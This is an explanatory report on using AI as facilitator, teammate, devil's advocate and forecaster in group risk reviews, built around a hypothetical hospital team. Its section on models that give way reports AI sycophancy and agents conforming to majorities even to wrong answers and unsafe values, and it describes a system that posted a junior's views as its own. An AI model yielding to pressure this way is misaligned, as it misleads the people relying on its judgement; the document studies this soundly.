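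But split votes fell from half of all groups to fewer than a fifth. A split vote has some value in a risk review because the hospital's management can see from it that a question is still open. Management gets no such warning when a team agrees on a wrong answer.

Some groups also agreed on the best candidate even though not every member had seen enough facts to justify the choice. Córdova and colleagues counted how many members of each group had, by the end, seen enough facts to put the best candidate clearly ahead. All three members had in about a third of groups, with or without AI. In the other groups, correct unanimous votes rose from 6 of 31 without AI to 29 of 61 with it, so most of the improvement came from groups in which at least one member had not seen enough facts.

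These people may have reasonably trusted a colleague who said that candidate A looked strongest. Still, some groups reached a premature consensus that happened to be right, partly because every group included one person whose own facts pointed to the best candidate from the start.

### More facts, but no better decisions

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave 281 groups of five a harder hidden profile. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a large sporting event. With each good point counted as +1 and each bad point as −1, the best city scored 6 on the full set of facts and its nearest rival scored 2. But each member saw only some of the facts, and in every member's set the rival scored higher.

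Some groups had no help, and others saw a single reminder that people might have different information. A third set had a human facilitator, who was another participant given instructions. In the remaining groups, GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. It had instructions to make sure everyone spoke and to keep track of the pros and cons.

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help. Neither the reminder nor the human facilitator made a clear difference. In 61 per cent of the groups with GPT-4o, every member contributed at least one fact, compared with 39 per cent of groups without help. GPT-4o named a particular person in 68 per cent of its messages ("Red, we haven't heard from you"), while human facilitators did so in 25 per cent. A facilitator who feels awkward about singling people out may not prompt the one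 person who knows the crucial fact.

The extra facts did not improve the final choice. The majority picked the best city in 31 per cent of groups without help, 30 per cent with a human facilitator and 23 per cent with GPT-4o, and these differences could have been due to chance. If the groups had added up the points raised in their discussions, about 60 per cent would have chosen the best city, both without help and with GPT-4o. Many groups had the necessary facts in the chat but did not use them. In an analysis of these choices, facts about the initial favourite counted nearly twice as much as facts about the best city.

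### Why the two experiments may differ

The experiments differed in so many ways that no single difference can explain the results with certainty.

| | Córdova and colleagues | Alsobay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Three | Five |
| Preferences suggested by members' own facts | Three different candidates, one of them the best | The same wrong city for everyone |
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
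| Timing | When a message scored above 70 | Every 90 seconds, and on request |
| Arguments for a rival option | Yes | No |
| Pay | Bonus if all three chose the best candidate | Flat fee |
| Correct decision | All members vote for the best option | The majority picks the best option |

Members' initial preferences probably matter most. Three people who each start with a different favourite have to explain their choices, and one of them is already arguing for the right answer. But if all five members of a group start with the same wrong favourite, they may see no reason to reconsider even after a facilitator collects facts against it. Córdova and colleagues suggest giving all members the same wrong preference in a future experiment.

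The definition of a correct decision also favours the first experiment. Half of its groups without AI split their votes. A majority rule would have counted any with two votes for the best candidate as correct, which might have reduced the AI's advantage. The model may have helped partly by getting groups to agree, which the bonus for unanimity rewarded.

The counterarguments are another plausible cause, since they were the only messages designed to shake an early favourite. But participants also received summaries and prompts, and the experiment had no groups that received only one kind of message. (An AI assigned only to object is a separate case with its own evidence.)

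A facilitator has a fair chance of helping the hospital team if the pharmacist, the nurse and the engineer come to the meeting worried about different things, because the team then resembles the three-person groups. If all six members think from the start that the ordering agent is safe, the team is more like the five-person groups. The evidence for AI facilitation is weakest in this situation, which is also the one that most concerned Janis.

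### An AI with facts of its own

An AI teammate can bring in facts that nobody has mentioned, but its value depends on how much information it has. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) asked 81 student teams to choose one of four pilots for an airline. The teams talked face to face for up to half an hour. Some could consult "Alex", a GPT-3.5 chatbot that the researchers introduced as part of the team without saying how much information it had.

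Teams of three people without the chatbot Alex picked the best pilot 28 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 68 per cent when Alex was given all the facts. It was 29 per cent when teams had two people plus Alex, and Alex was given only one member's share of the facts. In those teams, the chatbot in effect replaced the third person without making the decisions better or worse.

Alex had only partial facts and recommended a wrong pilot. Most teams did not follow the recommendation, and they questioned Alex more often than the other teams did. But they usually went back to what they had preferred before the discussion. Eight of these teams chose correctly, and all eight had a member who already favoured the best pilot.

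These teams also mentioned more of the facts that only one member or the chatbot had, 58 per cent against 39 per cent in teams without AI. As with the sporting event, sharing more facts was not enough. Much of the additional discussion was about Alex's facts, which the teams covered roughly two to three times as intensively as the facts that only one of the two people had. A surprising output from a model about drug suppliers could likewise draw the hospital team's attention away from what the pharmacist knows.

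The 68 per cent figure is of limited use to a risk team, because nobody can give a model all the relevant facts when only the specialists know half of them. If someone had already collected those facts, the team would have much less need to meet. A model given the supplier's manual but no information about the ward is closer to the version of Alex that had only one member's share of the facts. A current model would reason better than GPT-3.5 from the same facts, but it would still lack the ones that only the specialists know.

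*The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making* (Hsu, 2026), a master's thesis from Taiwan, studied groups of three people and an AI agent working on a hidden profile task through the messaging app LINE. In some groups the agent asked questions to draw out information, in others it pulled together what people had said, and in others it did both. The comparison groups, in which the agent did not intervene, were the most accurate.

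When the agent only asked questions, people shared more of their privately held facts, but the questions gave them more to keep in mind and left them less satisfied and less in control of the decision. When the agent only summarized, people found it more pleasant to work with but shared too few new facts to make better decisions. When it did both, the summaries offset some of the strain from the questions, but these groups still did no better than groups without the agent.

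One limitation Hsu lists is the influence of members who preferred the right option from the start. If chance put more of these members in the comparison groups, that alone could explain those groups' lead. But the result is consistent with the sporting event experiment, where a model also got people to say more without improving their decisions. A facilitator that collects facts has to leave the team time to work out what those facts mean together.

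### A teammate that talks the most

SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes an experiment by Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, on how an AI teammate affects the people around it. Thirty-three groups discussed in a chat whether to send rescuers up a mountain for a stranded climber. Seventeen groups had three students, and the other 16 had two students and an AI instructed to behave like a peer. The AI was built on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap Google model.

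The AI wrote more than either student in all 16 groups. Automated analysis of the chats showed that its messages contained less new information than the students' and less content per turn. The students in these groups also responded less to each other's points, with an average score of 0.065 for responding to others, compared with 0.098 in the groups without AI. They felt that influence was shared less equally, and they felt less valued when the AI's share of the conversation was larger.

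These effects were present from the first exchanges, rather than building up as the students tired of the AI. But the experiment compared two students working with an AI to three students working without one, so some of the difference may come from having one fewer person to respond to. The rescue task also had no right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the groups with an AI made worse decisions.

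For a risk team, the loss of contact between people may still be the most serious finding. The specialists will discover the double dose only if they connect one another's facts, and they may miss the connection if they are all busy answering the model. A developer can limit how often and how much a model writes, but the habit of turning to the model first is harder to fix.

An AI teammate may also help a full team less than it helps a person working alone. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes workshops at Procter & Gamble in which AI helped individuals, but Córdova and colleagues note that teams with AI did not perform significantly better than teams without it.

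### Words and manners that spread

A model can influence a discussion even after people have stopped using it. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) had 97 people answer customer complaints with ChatGPT, which was set to write warmly for some and formally for others. Each person then talked to an interviewer for about five minutes about how a team should handle such complaints. The interviewers did not know which version the person had used.

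People who have just handled a complaint about a buffering film will mention films and buffering, so the researchers controlled for topic by comparing the words each person had read with the words someone in the other group had read. On average, each utterance contained 3.00 words from the person's own ChatGPT sessions and 2.79 from the other person's. The difference is small but statistically clear, and it appeared in conversation with a human, with no AI present.

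In a second experiment, 20 teams solved a puzzle about cursed treasure chests over video while a voice assistant gave hints. The experiment tested whether teams would adopt the assistant's words, for example by switching from "diamonds" to "gems". After the assistant used its word for a central part of the puzzle, the share of mentions using that word rose by about 6 percentage points, and by 15 points when the voice sounded human and the hints were useful. The assistant played recordings and did not use a language model, and people also pick up words from one another. Riedl and colleagues also report that the assistant affected what the teams paid attention to and how far members shared an understanding of the task.

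The name given to a hazard can determine who feels responsible for it. If a model's summary lists the double dose under "product-matching errors", the team may assign it to the engineer and forget the infusion pump. No experiment here tested whether adopting a model's wording makes a team miss something, but a chair can reduce the risk by asking the model to use the specialists' phrases in its summaries.

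The tone of an AI member also affects a group. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) placed 905 people in three-person chats, many of which included one or two AI members with ordinary names. The groups spent ten minutes ranking survival equipment, debating an ethical dilemma or writing a story. Some AI members were supportive and encouraged agreement, while others were contrarian. Participants were not good at telling which members were AI.

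Supportive AI members improved discussion quality, as judged by outside raters. Contrarian ones made it worse and lowered psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up without being punished or embarrassed. These effects remained after the researchers accounted for how well each person could spot the AI.

A hospital is unlikely to put a disguised AI in a safety meeting, but a specialist who pastes a model's replies into the team's chat without saying so has a similar effect. The better ratings for supportive AI also warrant some caution, because a member who encourages everyone and works towards consensus makes a meeting pleasant, and Janis found pleasant meetings with little criticism in the records of the Bay of Pigs.

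### Choosing a role, a channel and a time

Facilitator is a safer role than teammate for an AI in a risk team, because the model does not need to know the hospital and members have room to use their own knowledge. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), students from different disciplines wanted an AI that could switch between mediating, advising and challenging. Some said it could raise objections without the personal baggage of a human colleague. But they doubted an AI could give advice and stay neutral, and some gave its judgement less weight because it cannot take responsibility for being wrong.

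Even an AI facilitator can take over part of the chair's job. Participants in *The New Social Image* (2026) often saw a highly competent, proactive AI as boss-like and felt it overshadowed the team's leader. They saw an equally competent but less proactive AI more as a teammate. The hospital's risk manager could keep control of the agenda and the final vote, and use the AI to write summaries and check who has not spoken.

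Public and private messages led to the same number of correct decisions in the hiring experiment, so teams can choose between them on other grounds. Participants preferred the public facilitator on all eight questions about its usefulness, and the preference was clear on seven. People with private assistants disliked that everyone received different messages. A public summary also lets the nurse correct a mistake about the ward, and it can go into the minutes. If six private assistants each summarise the meeting differently, nobody can check all the summaries.

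Private messages have an advantage where rank keeps people quiet. A public prompt puts pressure on a junior member in front of the doctor and the chair, and Córdova and colleagues cite earlier research in which private prompts worked better than public ones. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested an AI that helped bring a junior member's view into the discussion. Juniors typed about 709 characters with this help and 578 without it, though the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A mix would suit the hospital, with summaries for everyone and private invitations to people who have said little.

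No experiment has compared fixed and adaptive message timing while keeping everything else the same. Adaptive timing was part of the more successful design, and people who received a message from GPT-4o every 90 seconds found it more distracting than a human facilitator. But those messages averaged 79 words, against nine for the human facilitators, so their length may also have been distracting. An adaptive system also depends on its threshold for intervening. Córdova and colleagues set theirs using a scoring guide and some pilot conversations, and they say it needs proper testing. A model that reads the chat cannot detect a doubt that nobody has typed, so it would still be worth having a fixed pause before the vote for each specialist to write down any remaining worry.

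Most of these groups were strangers who met once for less than an hour, while a hospital team may work together for years. In *Out of sync* (2026), student teams worked with one of two AI agents for five weeks. Teams with a supportive agent rated their collaboration lower at first than teams with an agent that focused on the thinking, but rated it higher later. A hospital that compares facilitators at a single meeting could therefore easily choose the wrong one.

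## AI as devil's advocate

The facilitator that Córdova and colleagues tested raised objections and also helped in other ways. Other researchers have used a language model only to raise objections, giving it the devil's advocate role that Janis recommended for one member of a group.

The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, which from 1587 had an official argue against each candidate for sainthood. The Church dropped the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. Hitchens believed what he said, whereas the official had objected because the post required it. Experiments on people suggest that an objector's sincerity affects how listeners think. This matters for language models because people know that a model objects on instruction.

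### Assigned critics and real dissenters

Management researchers have compared three ways for a group to reach a decision. In devil's advocacy, some members attack a proposal. In dialectical inquiry, they also offer a counterproposal. In a consensus group, members talk until everyone can accept a decision. In a 1986 experiment, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found that the first two methods produced better recommendations than consensus, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their decisions more readily. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) found a similar trade-off among fast-rising middle managers. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found devil's advocacy more effective than relying on an expert's recommendation.

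A group can improve a plan by dropping a bad idea, without anyone thinking of a new one. Cosier notes that dialectical inquiry, unlike devil's advocacy, requires critics to specify an alternative course of action. He suggests that managers might get the benefits without that extra step. A risk team has more reason to require it, because criticizing the risks already on its list does not identify the missing ones.

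The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that assigned critics could replace real ones. She describes two experiments that compared them in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). In the first, groups of four considered how much money an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. They sat behind partitions and communicated by computer, so the researchers could control every message. All the participants favoured a low award, below $150,000, and each saw that two others agreed. In some groups, the fourth member argued for a high award and appeared to believe in it. In others, that member made the same arguments after the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

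Afterwards, participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a real dissenter had the most ideas of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts in support of the position they already held, apparently because the assigned objections had helped them convince themselves that they were right.

The other experiment is closer to a risk team's work because it counted ideas. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, had groups discuss a management problem for eight rounds and then asked each participant for as many solutions as possible. An accomplice typed the same scripted objections in every version. Some groups did not know what their devil's advocate thought, some knew the advocate agreed with the majority, and some knew the advocate believed the objections. None of these versions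 led to more or better solutions. Only authentic dissent did, from someone who held the minority view and had not been assigned the role.

Nemeth suspects that people engage less with a role-player because they cannot change that person's mind. A dissenter who persists despite disapproval also shows conviction, which makes listeners consider that they may be wrong. By either explanation, an AI objector is at a disadvantage, because it has no standing in the group to lose and its instruction to object still applies even if someone persuades it.

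These were small groups exchanging typed messages, but research on working adults suggests the same. In 2002, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups agreed from the start and others were split, and some of each used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from seeking mainly information that supported their preference, partly because disagreement made the groups less confident. However, a wider search does not guarantee a better choice. Stasser and Titus found that early disagreement did not help student groups identify the best candidate.

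### Premortems

In a premortem, everyone looks for problems, so nobody has to play devil's advocate. The leader asks the team to imagine that the plan has failed, and each member privately writes down reasons for the failure before the team shares them. People contribute what they actually believe, and raising a doubt no longer seems disloyal because the leader has asked for it.

Gary Klein, the psychologist who devised the premortem, gives examples in his 2007 article *Performing a Project Premortem*. In one project, the session revealed that the developers of an algorithm had already found a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In another, an executive pointed out that the team would not have time to prepare a business case before a company review. Nobody had mentioned time limits in the 90-minute meeting that launched the project. Klein chose these successes to illustrate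 his own method, so they show what a premortem can achieve but not how often it does so.

Collins's *The premortem* describes a more direct test by Gallop and Bischoff (2016). They trained 101 experienced programme managers and engineers in either brainstorming or the premortem and had them assess a project in teams of four to six. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed more effective changes to the plan. They also found more "black swans" that people in the historical case behind the exercise had missed. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a dissertation on the same technique, uses the term for unprecedented, hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic risks.

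Collins also reports a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues in which 178 students evaluated a plan using several methods. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan the most. In the companion chatbot workshops, by contrast, teams with AI listed more harms but felt less anxious about the product. Lower confidence is useful only if it is warranted, but an uneasy team is at least likely to keep looking for problems.

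None of these experiments involved AI, but they suggest that the six specialists at the invented hospital should write their own premortem before seeing a model's objections, because the premortem has the best evidence for adding risks to a list.

### An objector aimed at the AI or at the majority

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran the first main experiment with an AI objector, reported in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. The objector had two possible targets. The researchers recruited 350 people, who formed 120 groups, mostly of three. Each group judged whether eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Members first answered alone, then saw a prediction from a program called RiskComp, discussed the case and voted.

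The researchers had removed Black defendants with fewer than ten previous offences from RiskComp's training data to give it a blind spot. In the test, its predictions were right for 37.5 per cent of such defendants and 62.5 per cent of the others. Participants had practised on cases that included no one from the excluded group. RiskComp was right in 75 per cent of those cases, so participants had reason to trust it too much.

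The objector was GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model. In some groups it only posted three short questions at the start, while in others it kept replying, objecting whenever the system judged that a participant's message contained an argument for the view under attack. In 56 of the groups with an objector, it argued against RiskComp's prediction, and in the other 40 it argued against the view that most members had held before the discussion.

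| | Against RiskComp's prediction | Against the group's majority |
|---|---|---|
| Questions at the start only | No clear change in accuracy (28 groups) | No clear change (23 groups) |
| Replies throughout | Higher accuracy (28 groups) | No clear change (17 groups) |

The one successful design raised accuracy by 0.135 standard deviations compared with the 24 groups that had no objector. On a case that 60 per cent of groups judge correctly, that is a gain of about 7 percentage points, or roughly half a case more judged correctly out of eight.

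The evidence for this gain is weak. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.002 to 0.269, so it barely excludes zero. Chiang and colleagues also compared four designs with the same groups. Even if no design had any effect, four independent tests would have about a 19 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result at the 5 per cent level. The lack of an effect in groups where the devil's advocate challenged the majority is also weak evidence, since one of those designs had only 17 groups.

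The improvement came mainly from defendants of the kinds RiskComp had been trained on. Groups did not become reliably better at rejecting its wrong predictions about defendants poorly covered by its training data. The objector had the prediction and the defendant's profile but no information about those gaps in the data. It sometimes generated questions about whether RiskComp was biased, but it had no evidence to answer them. An objector for the hospital would likewise need the supplier's contract and the agent's test results to raise more than general doubts.

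Chiang and colleagues suggest that attacking the majority may not have worked because the model's arguments were too unimaginative to win people over, or because the attacks made members less confident and less willing to talk. Discussions were shorter when the interactive objector attacked the majority than when it attacked RiskComp. People can question a program's prediction without embarrassing a colleague. If a team already has a model's list of dangers, that list may be a safer target for an AI objector than the majority's view.

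Groups using the successful design had the highest accuracy but the lowest opinion of their own performance. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than groups without an objector did (3.82 against 4.41 out of 5). As in the older research on managers, conflict seems to have improved decisions but somewhat reduced goodwill. A chair who judges an objector by how much the team enjoyed the meeting might therefore drop one that improves decisions.

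### One junior and three seniors

A hospital team also has ranks, unlike the groups of strangers in that experiment. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, put three "seniors" and one "junior" in each of 12 groups. Until the end, everyone believed that the seniors would decide whether the junior received extra pay. The groups chose a new team leader and a contractor. The instructions steered seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one, so the junior usually held the minority view.

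Each group completed one task without AI and one with GPT-4o as devil's advocate. About every eight messages, GPT-4o acknowledged the majority's reasoning and then questioned it. Both juniors and seniors were more satisfied with the process and the decision when the AI took part. Juniors' psychological safety rose from 3.67 to 4.08 on a seven-point scale, but a change that small among 12 people could easily be due to chance.

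*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) gives a fuller account, with 96 people in 24 groups. Its results for AI counterarguments match the 2025 paper's so closely that they apparently come from the same 12 groups, so they are not a replication. The other 12 groups used a system that also let the junior send private messages to the AI, which rephrased each one and posted it as its own opinion. Seniors did not know about this channel, and the AI kept producing its own objections so that seniors could not guess which ones came from the junior.

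The researchers expected this disguise to protect juniors. The averages on the same seven-point scale show the opposite.

| Juniors' ratings | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI rewords the junior's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The first row can be misleading because the column without AI averages all 24 juniors, while each of the other columns covers only 12. The juniors who received counterarguments averaged 3.67 without AI. For the average of all 24 to be 4.25, the other 12 must have averaged about 4.83, so rewording coincided with a fall of more than one and a half points.

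Interviews suggest why. Seniors often disregarded what the AI wrote, and one admitted, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it". This did not hurt the junior when the AI had produced the argument, but when the argument was the junior's own, the junior watched three seniors dismiss it and could not defend it without revealing whose it was. Some juniors also found the reworded version too formal, or thought it came too late because they had to wait for the AI's next turn.

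With only 12 juniors in each version, the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. A channel that everyone knows about might also work differently from a secret one. Still, inviting a quiet person to speak differs in practice from speaking in that person's place. If the nurse privately tells the model about the infusion pumps, the model should encourage the nurse to raise the point, or ask permission to pass it on in wording the nurse approves.

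About 80 per cent of the groups' final decisions followed the seniors' preference, so a junior can feel more satisfied while the seniors' view still usually prevails. Because there was no correct option, this does not show that the groups chose badly. In a safety review, however, an objector that leaves everyone feeling heard could make a decision seem more legitimate than the discussion justifies.

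### Does an AI objector widen the list of scenarios?

Neither AI experiment answers this question, because neither counted scenarios. The studies that did count new ideas or risks used people.

| Study | Source of the challenge | Main outcome | New options counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemeth's injury case | Real dissenter or devil's advocate | Participants' own thoughts for and against | No |
| Nemeth and colleagues | Real dissenter or devil's advocate | Number and quality of solutions | Yes |
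| Schulz-Hardt and colleagues | Split group or devil's advocate | How one-sidedly groups looked for information | No |
| Gallop and Bischoff | Premortem | Creative and plausible risks | Yes |
| Chiang and colleagues | Language model | Accuracy, reliance on an AI's predictions and views of the teamwork | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Language model | Safety, satisfaction and workload | No |

An objection can even shorten a risk list. Suppose most of the hospital team thinks the double dose is a serious danger. A model instructed to oppose the majority will argue that the danger is far-fetched, and the team may delete it from the list. The model will argue for caution only when the team is complacent, so a chair who wants more scenarios has to ask for them.

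Some of an objector's effects also go unrecorded in the minutes. In a hypothetical meeting, a team starts with 20 scenarios. Without AI, its members would voice six doubts, each adding a scenario, for a total of 26. With an AI objector, the AI adds two scenarios, members think of three more in reply, and the team drops one that comes under attack. But members voice only one of their six doubts because they assume the AI is covering the objections. The list ends at 20 + 2 + 3 − 1 + 1 = 25. From the minutes, the AI appears to have helped the list grow by five, although the team would have found one more scenario without it.

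Only a comparison between similar teams could reveal doubts that members keep to themselves. Researchers could give teams a case with known hazards and compare how many they find with an AI objector, a human devil's advocate, a premortem or ordinary discussion. Until someone runs that experiment, the best guess about whether a model helps depends on its task. When asked to list possible failures, language models have added to experts' lists, as they did for the radiotherapy software. There is no comparable evidence that asking a model only to criticise a conclusion makes people think of further dangers, and Nemeth's work gives some reason to expect that people will mostly defend the conclusion.

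### Why its objections might help

A human devil's advocate risks annoying the team, and Chiang and colleagues cite research in which people in that role worried whether the group would accept them. A model has no career or friendships in the hospital, so it can question the risk manager's favourite safeguard as readily as the newest member's. The nurse then does not have to risk annoying the team by being blunt.

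An AI devil's advocate can also support a lone dissenter. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that a majority gets its power from unanimity, and that a single challenger frees others to disagree even when the challenger is wrong. One junior in the experiment with seniors was relieved not to be the only one who stood out. If an AI's objection has this effect, it could widen the discussion even when it is a poor one. The lower marginalisation scores are consistent with that, but juniors who received counterarguments did not write more than they did without AI.

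More discussion can also expose mistakes. Groups with the interactive objector to RiskComp wrote about 200 words more than groups without one. Interactive objectors sometimes asked particular members for their reasons without being programmed to. One reminded a group that a defendant it had taken for a juvenile was 21.

### Why a team might stop listening

The most obvious weakness of an AI devil's advocate is its stock objections. GPT-3.5 sometimes repeated the same argument or generated questions about facts that were not in the case file, and participants began to joke about it or ignore it. Current models produce more varied and specific objections, but a model without the details of a case can still produce only general ones.

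People may discount even a good objection when its source is required to object. One senior said that the AI was a useful trigger at first but became easier to ignore as the discussion went on. Chiang and colleagues had hoped that a language model could avoid the insincerity of a human role-player by presenting "genuine opposing viewpoints". But the model would have argued the other side just as fluently if instructed to, so its viewpoints do not seem genuine.

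A model may come closer to genuine dissent if it assesses the case before seeing the team's answer, as in a sealed comparison, because it may then disagree without being told to. The team would know that the objection came from the model's own assessment of the file and could ask what led to it. However, these experiments did not test whether people take such disagreement more seriously than assigned criticism.

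An AI objector can also replace human ones. A chair who has ticked a box marked "AI challenge" may feel less need to ask the nurse for doubts, and a doctor may see no point in raising an awkward question that the AI's output is bound to include. The experiments did not measure this, but the rewording system shows how it could happen, since it gave juniors a way to dissent without speaking up and left them feeling less influential. Asking people for their objections before showing them the AI's avoids much of the problem.

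### Models that give way

An AI devil's advocate is of little use if it stops objecting once the team pushes back. Models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Training on people's preferences probably contributes to this, because raters tend to like answers that support their views. In a related effect, GPT-4 echoed physicians' diagnoses in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

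Models also follow majorities of other models. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes research from *Science Advances* in which groups of AI agents reached consensus by adopting the most popular opinion, without being told to. Two follow-up studies found that the same tendency can lead models to accept wrong answers and unsafe values. In one test, models that did very well on a simple visual task when alone confidently gave wrong answers under the kind of group pressure Asch put on his students.

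The agents in this research were responding to one another. A model in a hospital meeting responds to six people and has been told to disagree, which may make it maintain an objection for longer. But the result casts doubt on using a panel of AI critics that discuss the case together. If one critic has found the double dose and four have not, it may drop its objection in response to the other four. Running the critics in separate sessions prevents them from influencing one another in this way.

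Seniors in the experiment with juniors noticed that the AI's position shifted with the group's consensus, and some thought less of it as a result. The shifts may have come from the system's design rather than sycophancy. It regularly summarised the majority's opinion and then argued against it, so when that opinion changed, the AI's arguments changed too. To the people in the chat, this can look as unprincipled as giving in to the group.

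Both problems matter less if the chair treats the objection as a written claim that stands until someone produces evidence against it. Even if the engineer got the model to agree in the chat that the agent would never order the wrong strength, the team would still need to see a test in which the agent rejected such an order.

### Asking for a missing scenario

Suppose the hospital team has 20 scenarios, none of them about drug strengths, and is leaning towards approving the ordering agent. The risk manager types, "Play devil's advocate against our decision to approve the agent." The model generates three objections: staff may rely on the agent too much, its data may contain errors, and hackers could break in. These objections apply to almost any hospital software. The team already has entries on training, data checks and security, so it answers each objection in a sentence and becomes more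 confident about approving the agent.

In a new conversation, the manager provides the case file and the 20 scenarios but leaves out the team's view. The prompt now reads, "Describe one way a patient could be harmed that is not on this list. Give every step from the cause to the harm. For each step, say what evidence would show that it cannot happen here and who could supply it. If you find no such scenario, say so." The model might return a chain of steps like this one.

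| Step | Evidence that would refute it | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The usual strength runs out and the supplier offers double strength | A contract that rules out substitutions without approval | Pharmacist |
| The agent orders it because the product name matches | A test order in which the agent rejects the different concentration | Engineer |
| A nurse sets the infusion pump as usual, and the patient gets a double dose | A pump that reads the strength from the package and adjusts the flow | Nurse |

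The model can fill in the supplier and the product name using the file and general knowledge of pharmacies. It has no information about how this ward sets its pumps, so its last step is a guess. But the guess gives the team a specific question to ask the nurse, who knows the answer and had no reason to think it mattered. The prompt therefore also helps with the hidden-profile problem, because each step directs the team to the one member who has the relevant fact.

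The column of evidence protects the team from the model's mistakes. Most of the models' scenarios in the study of chemical-plant diagrams were invalid, so the team should expect to reject some. To reject a scenario, the team needs to refute only one step. If the agent refuses a different concentration in the test order, the team can record the result and move on, but if the agent accepts the order, the scenario goes on the list. A reply to the weak prompt takes less time to read but contains nothing the team can check.

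A model may also invent a scenario just because the manager asked for one, even though the manager invited it to report finding none. Its answer therefore doesn't prove that the list is complete or incomplete.

No experiment has compared these two prompts, so the case for the more demanding one rests on Cosier's distinction between attacking a plan and specifying an alternative, and on the models' record of suggesting additional failures when asked. Similarly, the 2026 paper on juniors and seniors recommends short questions that bring out missing considerations over direct rebuttals. It also recommends that every member reply briefly to an objection, or rate it, before the group votes. The hospital team might, for example, receive three objections shortly before the vote, each with a written answer from the specialist who can check it. Seniors would find these harder to ignore than a new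 message after every eighth line of chat.

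## Estimating probabilities and severity with AI help

Once the hospital team has dealt with the objections to its list, it has to estimate the probability and severity of each remaining scenario. A language model can supply both within seconds. There is better evidence about models' probabilities than about their lists or objections, because forecasters have scored predictions against outcomes for decades. Severity is harder to check, since people seldom agree on what the right rating would have been.

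### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*f* − *o*)²

Here *f* is the forecast probability, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and *N* is the number of forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose the pharmacist makes three forecasts about an antibiotic for the next three months: an 80 per cent chance that the supplier runs out, a 30 per cent chance that the price rises and a 10 per cent chance of a recall. The supplier runs out, the price stays the same and the manufacturer recalls the drug. The squared gaps are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, which average 0.31. The first two forecasts were good, but the confident miss on the recall made the pharmacist's score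 worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50 per cent every time.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Brier score as a proper scoring rule, a kind of score that discourages unjustified confidence. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they really believe. The Brier score also rewards calibration, meaning that events given a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time.

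The score works poorly for rare events unless there are a great many of them. Suppose the yearly chance of a wrong-strength order is 10 per cent, and one team estimates 10 per cent while another estimates 6. In nine years out of ten no such order occurs, and the team with the worse estimate gets the better score (0.0036 against 0.01). The better estimate scores better on average, but only by 0.0016 a year. That advantage would reach twice its standard error only with records from about 900 comparable hospital-years. Researchers therefore test forecasters on questions that come in large numbers and resolve quickly, which few questions about the ordering agent do.

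### How AI compares with the best human forecasters

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting predictions from political and economic experts. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock found the predictions barely more accurate than guesses. Tetlock later identified a small group of much better forecasters, whom he called superforecasters. Researchers now use them as the standard for measuring AI.

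The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock heads, runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked first, with entries from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind.

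Harford gives the autumn scores on an index where 100 is perfect and always saying 50 per cent earns 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and language models without special tuning just over 61. Even the best forecasters, human or AI, are a long way from certainty. A forecaster could earn 68.9 by giving a 68.9 per cent chance to each of a series of events that all happened, which corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.10.

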